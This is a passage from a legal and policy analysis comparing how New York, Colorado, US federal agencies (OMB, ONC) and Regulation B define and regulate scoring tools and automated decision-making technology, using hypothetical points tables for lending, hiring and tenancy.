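An employer can also fall outside Local Law 144 because of how its tool was made, since the law covers a tool only if a computer helped to identify its inputs and weights. Wright and colleagues mention techniques that evade this technical definition as a possible way to avoid the law, but they give no example of an employer that used one. Nearly all the disputes that Groves and colleagues describe are about how much employers rely on their tools.

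This is probably because reliance is easier to change. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who decide how to build them and are often reluctant to share data even with an auditor. An employer may not know whether a person or a computer set the weights, and would have to replace the tool to change that. But it can rely less on the tool by rewriting its hiring policy so that the score counts for slightly less than an interview. Many banks in the EU build their own scorecards, so redesign is a more practical way for them to avoid the AI Act.

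Groves and colleagues note that the technique condition excludes models whose weights people set by hand, even if those people meant to discriminate. Table A is one such model. But Groves and colleagues overstate the restriction when they add that the definition limits the law to deep learning (neural networks with many layers), because a computer also sets the weights in simpler models, such as the logistic regression behind Table B.

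The technique condition may still matter more than the interviews suggest. An employer whose recruiters wrote their own keyword filters and minimum requirements has little reason to call an auditor, so auditors would seldom hear about such employers. If these filters are common in the software large companies use to track applications, the condition exempts many employers that never tried to avoid the law. That would explain some of the missing reports, but nobody has surveyed employers about who set the weights in their tools.

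Wright and colleagues recommend defining an AEDT by its purpose. Their definition would include any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how it was built or how the employer uses it. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by giving the score a low weight, and the city would not need development records to decide whether a tool was covered. The law would also apply to the call centre's Table A, and perhaps to a spreadsheet in which a recruiter adds up interview marks.

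## Colorado: from AI systems to automated decision-making technology

Colorado's 2024 act applied to AI systems, which it defined, like the EU AI Act, as systems that infer how to generate their outputs. The 2026 act that replaced it applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which only has to process personal data and compute an output that helps with a decision. How a scoring rule was made now hardly matters in Colorado, except in an exclusion for spreadsheets.

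### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for an explicit or implicit objective, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition is close to the EU's but omits autonomy and adaptiveness, which exclude very little in the EU.

The main duties applied to high-risk systems, which made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as lending, housing or employment. An output was a substantial factor if it came from an AI system, assisted the decision and could alter the result. A score easily met this definition when a loan officer read it and could act on it, even if the officer would have made the same decision without it.

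The act also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Any tool had to meet one of those conditions to be high-risk, so the list excluded nothing that would otherwise have been high-risk.

A logistic regression was probably an AI system under this act, because a computer derives its weights from past cases. Colorado had no equivalent of paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines, which banks cite to argue that regression is outside the EU definition. A court would have had good reason to reject any argument from a lender that a finished scorecard only adds up points and infers nothing from an applicant's details. The same reasoning would have exempted a large neural network whose developer had fixed its weights before use.

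It was doubtful whether Table A counted as an AI system, because people had told the software exactly how to generate its output. The list of exclusions is weak evidence that it did. Lawmakers had little reason to mention calculators and spreadsheets unless they thought the definition of an AI system might include them, but legislatures often add such lists to reassure businesses. This list also qualified the term "high-risk" system, so it applied only to tools that already counted as AI.

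### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

The 2024 act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group then drafted a substitute, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), which dropped the term "AI system" from its title. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in court in April 2026.

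The Colorado General Assembly took up the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. Both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new act drops the duties to have risk assessment programmes, carry out impact assessments, and use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A lender whose scorecard falls under the new act therefore has much less to do than under the old one.

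Almost all of the new act, apparently including its repeal of the 2024 act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after that act's duties were due to begin. Morrison Foerster nevertheless concluded that the 2024 act would never take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan described it in November as "never implemented". Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that the suit could also delay the new act, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its start date as 1 January.

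### Personal data, computation and output

In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output". The output may be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or "other information", and someone must use that output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual.

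Personal data has the same meaning as in Colorado's privacy act, which covers information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person, but not publicly available information. Nearly every lender or landlord asks for an applicant's income, so this condition excludes little. A possible exception is a tenant score calculated only from eviction judgments, because the privacy act treats government records as publicly available. The attorney general's office seems to disagree. Its draft rules include courts among the sources of personal data that a business must name, according to a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

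The computation can be simple and need not involve learning from data. A program that adds eight points for a clean payment record and compares the total with a cut-off uses computation and produces a score. Table A, like Tables B and C, is therefore ADMT when software applies it.

The definition appears to cover tools that were never trained, although one provision seems to assume that every covered tool has been. It requires a company that supplies a covered tool to describe the data "used to train" it, but only "to the extent known", and the supplier of a hand-made table can state that it used no training data. The legislature also made machine learning relevant in the exclusion for spreadsheets, so it could have written the same condition into the main definition.

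Crenshaw's letter asked the attorney general to confirm that tools operating on "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", such as if-then cut-offs, are not covered because they exercise no discretion of their own. This would again exclude tables like this one. But the definition does not mention discretion, and the attorney general can clarify the act but not rewrite it. Accepting the request would also revive the old dispute about how a table was made. Every finished points table is deterministic, so the exemption would depend on whether people had set the criteria, and Table B would again be hard to classify.

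The definition probably does not cover a clerk who adds up points on paper, whichever scoring table the clerk uses, because paper does no computation and the act excludes calculators.

### Calculators and spreadsheets

The 2026 act lists 14 excluded technologies, most of them ordinary computing services such as firewalls, data storage and web hosting. Unlike the 2024 list, it has no general exception for tools that influence important decisions, so a listed tool can fall outside the law even if it influences one.

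The law attaches no conditions to the word "calculators". Even so, a court would probably not accept a lender's claim that a web page that turns six answers into a credit score is a calculator. The legislature expressly included scores in the definition, and a business could otherwise avoid the law by renaming its software.

The act excludes a spreadsheet only if a person has to analyse it and it does not use machine learning or large pre-trained AI models. Table A uses neither. If a loan officer considers the spreadsheet's total alongside the rest of the file, the lender has a good case for the exclusion. If the spreadsheet prints "reject" beside every total below 590, it seems to require no analysis.

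For Tables B and C, the exclusion also depends on whether a spreadsheet "uses" machine learning when it contains weights that a computer learned elsewhere. A lender could argue that its spreadsheet only adds numbers, and the attorney general could reply that the learned weights determine the score. The act does not define machine learning either, so the parties might also dispute whether logistic regression counts. New York's law covers any process "derived from" statistical modeling, so it fairly clearly includes a spreadsheet whose weights came from such modeling, while Colorado's "use" makes it easier for a lender to argue that its spreadsheet is excluded.

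The act also excludes tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that gives an applicant 585 points does more than that. Another exclusion, for chatbots and similar technology whose terms forbid using the content in consequential decisions, has little bearing on scoring tables.

### Which decisions count

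The law covers ADMT only if a business uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. Such decisions concern access, eligibility, selection or compensation in one of seven areas: education, employment, residential property, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

Prices and other terms count if they are reasonably likely to limit a person's access. Colorado's law can therefore cover a table that a bank uses only to set interest rates, whereas the European Commission's draft guidelines would not treat a system that only sets prices as high-risk. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general's office published in August, would define lending services to include instalment plans and any extension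 of credit. The draft has no exception like the Commission's for premium credit cards and travel loans.

The act removes nine kinds of activity from the term "consequential decision".

| Excluded activity | Effect on a scoring table |
|---|---|
| Low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling | none if the table helps decide who gets a loan or home |
| Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation | excludes a score that selects people to receive a credit card advertisement |
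| Spreadsheets that require "manual human analysis" and use no machine learning | may exclude Table A |
| Summarising or presenting information for human review | none if the tool produces an influential score |
| Narrow procedural tasks | none if the table makes a prediction or influences the decision |
| Cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability and anti-money-laundering controls | excludes a score for money-laundering risk |
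| Compliance with economic sanctions | excludes a score for possible sanctions matches |
| Fraud prevention, including identity checks | probably excludes a fraud score, even one that leads to a refusal |
| Routine academic administration and student support | none for lenders and landlords |

The spreadsheet exclusion appears here a second time, although a spreadsheet is not a decision. This version adds the word "manual," which slightly weakens the case for excluding a spreadsheet that ranks applicants automatically.

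Most of the act does not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except when those organisations make employment decisions. A hospital in Colorado could use the stroke score CHADS₂ without explaining each result under this act, though it must give patients a general notice about advanced technologies. But if it used a covered table to decide who qualifies for discounted care, it would have to describe the table's role and the information it relied on.

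### Affecting the outcome

Under the statute, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and "affects the outcome", for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The test in the 2024 act was whether an output could alter a decision, while the test in the 2026 act is whether it did. The difference matters when a score and a person agree. A score of 585 might support a refusal that the loan officer would have made anyway because the applicant's bank statements were false. The score could have altered the decision, but the lender can argue that it had no effect.

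The same problem arises in the New York hiring example, where candidate X got the job because of a regression score weighted at 30%, although both interviewers preferred Y. The employer appeared to need no audit in New York. Under Colorado's test, the score affected the outcome, and more than trivially, because it reversed the result. But if the score had also favoured Y, the employer could have argued that it changed nothing, even though the tool and the weights were the same. The attorney general might reply that the statute treats scoring as an effect in itself.

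A test based on the result also fits badly with the duty to give notice before using a covered tool, because the employer cannot yet know whether the score will change anyone's result. A cautious employer would notify every applicant, which is easy because the act accepts a prominent public notice.

### The attorney general's two standards

The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment in August.

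| | Standard 1 (broader) | Standard 2 (narrower) |
|---|---|---|
| An output is a de minimis factor if | its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
| Other factors mattered more | this alone does not make the output de minimis | the output may be de minimis if their role was significantly larger |
| Evidence that can defeat the presumption | the person recorded a view before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or relied on another documented cut-off | the person independently analysed substantial other information, which supported the result, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

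Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if a score or similar output concerned the individual, was consistent with the result, and was either reviewed by the decision-maker or used to screen the information the decision-maker saw. A business could rebut this presumption with evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) advised employers to expect coverage under either standard if a tool ranks or scores people.

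The choice between the standards matters most where people do much of the assessment. The department's August draft illustrates the required explanations with an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as each interviewer's score. With two interviewers, the automated score would supply a third of the total, which is far from trivial, so Standard 1 covers it. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews together counted twice as much, and the department's own example of a covered tool might then fall outside the law.

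SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, supported the narrower version, Standard 2, and asked the department to recognise that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. The technology association CCIA (2026) had complained in July that a "non-de minimis factor" was a much lower threshold than California's ADMT rules set.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. According to Crenshaw's October letter, the draft adopts Standard 2, keeps the presumption, and now accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence that a tool's output did not influence a decision. The August text required such a cut-off to be based on something other than the tool's output, such as a minimum grade average. If the revised rule keeps that limit, a lender could rely on a fixed minimum income that an applicant failed to meet, but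 not on its cut-off of 590 points, because the score is the tool's output.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy". Suppose a loan officer would agree with the scorecard in 90 of 100 cases without seeing the scores. If the officer sees the scores but ignores them, the presumption still applies to those 90 cases. This objection would be decisive if the lender could not rebut the presumption, but it can. The lender also controls the records of how its officers decide, and applicants have no access to them, so it is reasonable to expect the lender to produce the evidence.

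At the hearing on 26 October, industry groups asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified and joined two other groups in filing comments in favour of stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt certain rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The statute applies that deadline to the rules on explanations and consumer rights but makes a rule on material influence optional. The office does not appear to have published final rules by early December 2026.

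Businesses may get some leniency at first. Crenshaw quotes the department's non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties. Until 2030, a business generally has 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers curable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### A lender and a landlord

The hypothetical lender's software rejects every applicant who scores below 590. A hypothetical landlord scores applicants out of 100 for income, rental history and credit score. An employee then reads their references and bank statements before choosing a tenant.

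| User | Table | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | A | doubtful | yes |
| Lender | B | probably | yes |
| Lender | C | yes | yes |
| Landlord | A | probably, because of the credit score | depends on influence |
| Landlord | B | probably | depends on influence |
| Landlord | C | yes | depends on influence |

The landlord's Table A was probably covered in 2024 because it awards points for a credit score, which a credit bureau usually produces with a fitted model. If that model was an AI system, its output could alter the decision even though the landlord had set all the points by hand.

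Under the 2026 act, all three of the lender's tables have the same status because the score alone decides the result. The lender must explain its refusal to the applicant whose one late payment reduced the score to 585. The applicant cannot demand a correction of the score, because the act exempts scores and predictions, but can have the record of the late payment corrected if it is wrong. That correction would raise the score to 613 under the same table. Federal law already requires lenders to send notices when they refuse credit, and Colorado accepts these notices if they also include what the state act requires.

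A bank that builds a scorecard only for its own use has a user's duties but not a developer's. A vendor that sells scorecards has to tell its customers about material updates, including changes to model parameters that are likely to affect the scores. A vendor that refits Table B would normally have to tell customers that the weights had changed, but it could keep the new weights secret.

If the employee learns from a previous landlord that an applicant left owing six months' rent, the landlord using the score could show under Standard 2 that independent information played the larger role. An employee who looks only at the score and the data behind it has no such information. In a similar example from the department's August draft, a landlord charges a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a tenant's risk score for property damage is 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to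 disclose the score and the data used to produce it.

The 2026 act imposes narrower duties than the 2024 act but defines the technology more broadly, so Davis Wright Tremaine and Zweifel-Keegan are only partly right to call it narrower. Nobody has counted how many scoring rules each change affects. In consumer lending, the new act probably adds more scoring rules than it removes, because a lender that applies an automatic cut-off cannot deny that the score influenced the decision and can no longer avoid coverage by having set the weights by hand. In hiring and renting, Standard 2 could remove many fitted models that the 2024 act would have covered, provided that staff actually examine other evidence.

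### Insurers

Colorado has had a separate law for insurers since 2021. Section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's statutes forbids them to discriminate unfairly by using outside data about consumers, including credit scores, or algorithms and predictive models that use such data. It describes a predictive model as a process that uses mathematics and computation to find patterns in data and calculate the probability of an outcome, a description that fits logistic regression almost exactly. Table A does not find patterns in data, but software that applies it may count as an algorithm, because that term includes computational processes that inform human decisions about insurance.

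The source of the data therefore matters more than who or what chose the weights. A table that awards points for a credit score uses external data, whether experts or a regression set the points. The prohibition may not cover a table that uses only the answers on an insurer's own application form, even if a computer designed the whole table.

Under the 2026 act, an insurer subject to this law counts as complying with the ADMT rules in its insurance business. The exemption depends on the company rather than the tool. An insurer might therefore use Table C on its own application data without duties under either law, because the insurance law covers outside data and the insurer is exempt from the ADMT rules. The legislature gave the insurance commissioner power to make new rules on consumer notices, which could fill part of this gap. The exemption does not extend to employment, so an insurer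 that scores job applicants has the same duties as other employers.

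## US federal definitions based on learning from data

Two US federal definitions still depend on how a scoring rule was made, which Colorado's legislature largely stopped considering. Federal agencies use one to determine which of their own systems to treat as AI. The other concerns medical scores in the software that hospitals use for patient records. Both include rules that a computer derived from data, even simple ones, and exclude rules that people wrote.

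### The definition for federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues the rules for agencies' own use of AI. In March 2024 it published memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, OMB's director replaced it with the current memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which changed many of the duties but kept the definition of AI.

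Both memoranda use section 238(g) of the 2019 defense authorization act. Congress listed five kinds of AI there, and a system needs to match only one:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that can learn from experience and improve when it receives data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
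- a system meant to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task
- a system meant to act rationally, such as a robot or software agent that plans, reasons and learns in order to reach goals

The list alone leaves unclear whether a points table counts as AI. Even Table A might approximate a cognitive task, since a loan officer performs one when judging whether a borrower will repay, but a finished table does not learn from experience.

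OMB therefore added four points on reading the definition, and all four remain in M-25-21. The definition includes machine learning, including supervised learning. It excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" and software that only repeats an observed task exactly as it was done. No system is "too simple to qualify" because of low technical complexity, such as few parameters, a basic type of model or little training data. Finally, a system can qualify at any level of autonomy, with or without human oversight.

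Some commenters on OMB's first memorandum asked it to name automated decision-making systems in the definition, and one considered the definition too narrow and inconsistent with President Biden's executive order on AI (OMB, 2024). OMB kept the statutory definition, which Congress had also used in the AI in Government Act of 2020. A definition that named automated decision-making systems could have covered Table A, as Colorado's 2026 act does when software applies the table.

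### A federal lender with three tables

Suppose a federal loan programme refuses every applicant who scores below 590 on a scorecard. If the scorecard is Table A, the memorandum does not cover it, because experts wrote every rule. The statement about simplicity does not change this, since it only stops an agency from arguing that a model is too basic to be AI. The definition would cover a regression with two weights but not software that encodes a thousand pages of benefit rules.

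Table B is very probably AI. OMB does not mention logistic regression, but fitting weights to past loans with known outcomes is supervised learning. EU lenders can argue for an exemption from paragraph 49 of the European Commission's guidelines, which excludes systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule. The agency could not use that argument, because OMB has ruled out exemptions based on the type of model or the number of parameters.

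The agency's remaining argument is that a finished scorecard just follows fixed rules. This argument is weak because the exclusion contains the word "only", and the weights were not defined by people alone. M-25-21 also uses another statute's definition of "AI system". That definition includes "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms", and a model whose weights never change is static.

Table C is covered for the same reasons, and more clearly. The manual scorecard from the Fraunhofer experiment would also be covered because a regression set its weights, even though people chose its variables and ranges. Having experts redraw the ranges might take a bank's scorecard outside the EU definition, but a US agency's scorecard would still be covered unless the experts also set the weights.

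A scoring table is harder to classify if people set its points after studying repayment records. They defined the rules in that they chose each number, but they based those numbers on the records. OMB gives no test for this case.

A hand-written table can also rely on AI through its inputs. M-25-21 applies to any function of a system that "implements or is reliant on AI". If Table A awards points for a commercial credit score, and the credit bureau calculated that score with a fitted model, the part of the table that uses the score relies on AI.

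### What follows for an applicant

The memorandum's main protections apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on federal loans and benefits, assessments of patients' risk, and parole decisions. The loan programme's cut-off clearly meets the definition. A score that contributes only a little to an officer's judgement might not, so the "principal basis" condition is closer to New York's reliance test than to Colorado's.

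An agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. Applicants must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, though officials can grant waivers and exempt small pilots. The memorandum therefore protects an applicant rejected with 585 points under Table B, while an applicant with the same score under Table A has these protections only if other law provides them.

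In M-25-21, OMB also asks agencies to favour models that need less data and computing power and are easier to explain. A fitted points table is a good example of such a model, and it still counts as AI. The German banks, by contrast, want a model's simplicity to be a reason to exclude it from the law.

### The federal AI inventories

Each agency must list its uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) repeated the definition from section 238(g) and the exclusion of human-defined rules. For the following round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies that were unsure about a use to "err on the side of inclusion".

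Under these instructions, an agency that decides benefit claims with a logistic regression should list it, even if its lawyers doubt that regression is AI. An agency that uses Table A does not have to list the table. Agencies may not list every system the instructions cover, because the inventory depends on staff reporting them, and staff who have used the same regression for 20 years may never have thought of it as AI.

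A tool's absence from an agency's inventory would prove little by itself, as with a missing bias audit in New York. The agency may have written the scoring rule by hand, or may use it only for research or in a national security system, which OMB excludes. It may also have retired the tool, reported that once, and then dropped it from the inventory. An entry is ambiguous too, because a cautious agency may have listed a tool that falls outside the definition. To interpret an absence or an entry, an investigator would need to know who or what set the weights.

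### Predictive tools in patient records

The second definition comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. ONC runs a voluntary programme that certifies software for patient records, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule of January 2024 (ONC, 2024) divided the decision-support tools in this software into two groups.

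A "predictive decision support intervention" uses algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. An "evidence-based" intervention is any other tool that the software actively presents to users to inform a patient's care. It typically follows rules that people wrote. An example is a reminder to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks because a national guideline recommends one.

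Vendors had much heavier duties for predictive tools. From January 2025, they had to make 31 facts about each one available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's later history. These facts included who built and funded the tool, which data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks. Vendors also had to manage each tool's risks.

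ONC explained its definition with examples, which makes it far easier to apply to a regression than the EU's. ONC said the examples showed what would "likely" meet the definition, but that each real case would depend on its facts.

| Tool | What it measures | Predictive? | ONC's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE+ | risk of death or urgent readmission after a hospital stay | likely | learned from a large dataset |
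| eGFR | kidney function | likely | learned from a large dataset |
| APACHE IV | risk of death in intensive care | yes | trained on over 100,000 patients |
| SOFA | organ failure | likely not | experts agreed on the rules |
| NYHA classification | severity of heart failure | likely not | experts agreed on the rules |
| Body mass index | weight relative to height | likely not | the formula did not come from training data |
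| Growth chart | a child's weight compared with others of the same age | likely not | describes the distribution of one variable |

ONC named logistic regression as a common way to build the tools in the first group. It also wrote that its definition covered techniques from algebraic equations to machine learning, and both models that stay "locked" after training and models that keep learning. Because locked models are covered, a finished table is not excluded on the ground that it no longer infers anything.

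Whether a tool counts as predictive can depend on how it was made. A hospital program that sends each patient's message to a member of staff is likely predictive if it learned from past messages who usually replies to each kind. It is likely not predictive if it follows a list that somebody wrote, even if it sends messages to the same people and patients could not tell the difference.

### Why growth charts are outside the definition

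The growth chart is the most surprising exclusion, because a computer sets its numbers from data on a national sample of children. ONC reasoned that the chart describes how one variable is distributed and does not predict an outcome from other variables. ONC excluded unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without known outcomes, for similar reasons. Without a known outcome to compare with the tool's result, a vendor would struggle to report how accurate or fair the tool was.

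The same reasoning applies to binning. Suppose a computer divides patients' ages into five ranges with equal numbers of people, and doctors decide how many points each range gets. The table is probably not predictive, because the cutoffs depend only on the distribution of age. If the computer instead chooses the cutoffs that best separate patients who were readmitted from those who were not, it has derived a relationship from training data, and the table is probably predictive even if doctors assign all the points.

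This is close to the Fraunhofer researchers' view that a decision tree can raise a scorecard's level by choosing its ranges. But ONC's threshold is low enough to include simple regression, and it depends only on whether the data revealed a relationship with an outcome, not on how many options people left open.

### Requests for a narrower rule

Many commenters told ONC that its definition was too broad. One wanted it to cover only machine learning and only predictions not already common in medicine, and asked whether LACE+ and SOFA would count. ONC declined to exempt familiar tools, so the EU banks' argument based on long-established use would have failed with ONC.

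ONC also refused to limit the definition to high-risk tools or medical decisions. It pointed out that a scheduling program can affect the care people get, and cited research on racial bias in such programs. A points table that predicts which patients will miss an appointment would meet the definition if its weights came from a regression. Colorado's 2026 act, by contrast, excludes routine decisions such as scheduling.

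The duties covered fewer tools than the definition, applying only to predictive tools that a vendor of certified software supplied as part of its product. A hospital that built its own Table B did not have to publish anything under this rule. The clarifications in ONC's *Decision support interventions* let vendors decide whether a tool is predictive and state that ONC does not assess particular tools. New York City similarly lets employers judge whether its hiring law covers them, but ONC's list of named examples leaves vendors less room to decide in their own favor.

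ONC wrote that evidence-based tools were likely "another form of Artificial Intelligence", a rule-based one, under a definition that Congress had adopted in 2020. Less than three months later, OMB excluded systems defined only by human rules from AI under a different definition, section 238(g). The two offices could disagree without practical conflict because ONC's duties depended on whether a tool learned from data, not on whether it was called "AI".

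### A score fitted to data and then published

Many clinical scores are derived by regression and published as a table in a medical journal. Hospitals may then use the table unchanged for years, and a programmer who adds it to a hospital's software only copies the numbers.

LACE+, published in 2012, is a score of this kind, and ONC's example settles its status under the health rule. OMB's memorandum is less explicit, but the better view is that LACE+ is AI under its definition. A federal veterans' hospital that used LACE+ could argue that a programmer had typed in every rule and that the software could not learn. But a programmer who copies a weight has not defined it, and OMB's exclusion applies only if people defined all the rules.

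| Scoring rule, applied by software | OMB's memorandum | ONC's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | no | likely not |
| Table B | very probably | likely |
| Table C | yes | likely |
| Fitted score published as a fixed table | probably | likely |
| Growth chart | uncertain | likely not |

It is unclear whether the growth chart counts as AI under OMB's memorandum. It might, because a computer learned its parameters and OMB does not require a model to predict an outcome. An agency could argue that it doesn't, because describing children's weights is ordinary statistics and does not approximate a cognitive task.

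A score can combine points set by people with risk estimates that come from data. The researchers who created the stroke score CHADS₂ combined two earlier schemes and gave each risk factor one or two points. Because people set those points, software that displays only the total is arguably outside ONC's definition, as SOFA is. But the researchers calculated the stroke risk for each total from patient records, so software that displays this risk uses a relationship between score and outcome that came from data. The case for calling that software predictive is therefore stronger, even though the points are identical, but ONC did not discuss this case.

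Scores taken from clinical guidelines can also be hard to classify. One commenter asked about risk scores that follow a fixed clinical guideline, and ONC replied that it did not believe they would be predictive. But guideline committees often adopt scores that researchers fitted to data. ONC itself counted models that estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke as predictive, and such a model presumably remains predictive when a committee recommends it. A vendor would therefore have to find out where a guideline's numbers came from to classify its score.

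### The removal of the health duties

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove most of what depended on the distinction. The proposal, HTI-5, would have cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* announced that the proposal would also "fully remove" the requirements for AI "model cards", ONC's name for the published facts about each predictive tool. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC wanted to remove them because nobody had shown that the cards were useful in clinical practice and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. Certified software would still have to support both predictive and evidence-based tools.

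ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It was much more modest overall than the proposal, removing 14 criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it kept the proposed change for AI. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that the rule ended the model cards, and Nonalgorithmic reported that it also removed the risk-management duty.

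These duties still applied in early December but were about to end. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, though a few of its amendments start on 1 January 2027. The definition of a predictive tool seems to remain in place, because the rule's contents do not list it among the changed terms.

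The classification will then matter very little for a vendor that supplies LACE+. The score will still be predictive, but the vendor will no longer have to tell doctors which patients' records it came from or how well it performed in researchers' tests. Doctors can look up a published score like LACE+ in a journal, but not a Table B that the vendor fitted itself and never published, so the change removes more information about private scores than about well-known ones. Other federal rules, such as the ban on discrimination in health programmes, do not depend on this definition.

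## Rules that cover a score whether or not it is AI

Some rules apply to a score because of the decision it affects, whether or not it is AI. US credit and hiring rules from the 1970s and a 2024 rule on clinical tools cover Tables A, B and C. EU data protection law also covers all three tables when software applies them. These rules impose fewer duties than the AI statutes, and US agencies have cut back several of them since 2025.

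### Credit scoring under Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. In its official interpretations of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2014) applied the law to "all methods of credit evaluation", whether the lender relies on a person's judgement or a scoring system.

The regulation does sort scoring systems by how they were made, but only for one purpose. Its definition of a credit scoring system, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, covers any system that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant". Table A fits that description. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must also meet four conditions, which the Federal Reserve (2010) summarised:

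- Its data compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
- The developer built it to calculate credit risk for a legitimate business purpose, such as reducing losses from bad debts.
- The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender periodically validates it again.

Under Regulation B, every other system is "judgmental", even if nobody uses judgement to apply it. Table A is judgmental because experts chose its points. Tables B and C can meet the four conditions, but they stop meeting them if the lender never checks them against newer loans.

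The difference matters only for age. A lender with a validated system may give points for age, as long as applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. If a regression gives 12 points to applicants aged 50 to 61, the best-scoring range, and 7 to those aged 62 or over, the lender must raise the 7 to at least 12. With a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will fall at retirement. Table A therefore cannot give points for age itself. A lender that leaves age out can ignore the four conditions, as BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out.

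This is nearly the opposite of the EU's approach. Fitting a table to data may subject a European bank to the AI Act's duties, whereas in the US it allows a lender to score a variable that it otherwise could not.

### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either give the main reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

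The lender's reasons must be factors that the decision-maker actually reviewed, if the lender used a judgmental system, or factors that the system actually scored, if it used a credit scoring system. The official interpretation, which Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives* quotes, adds that a lender may not leave out a main reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

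The CFPB's interpretations do not require a particular method for choosing the main reasons, but they accept a comparison with applicants who only just passed. In the hypothetical lender's table, an applicant who just passes with 590 points has a low income (−10) and no late payments (0). The refused applicant, with 585 points, has a high income (13) and one late payment (−28). The refused applicant scores 23 points more on income but 28 fewer on late payments, so the late payment is the reason for the refusal. The calculation is the same for all three example tables.

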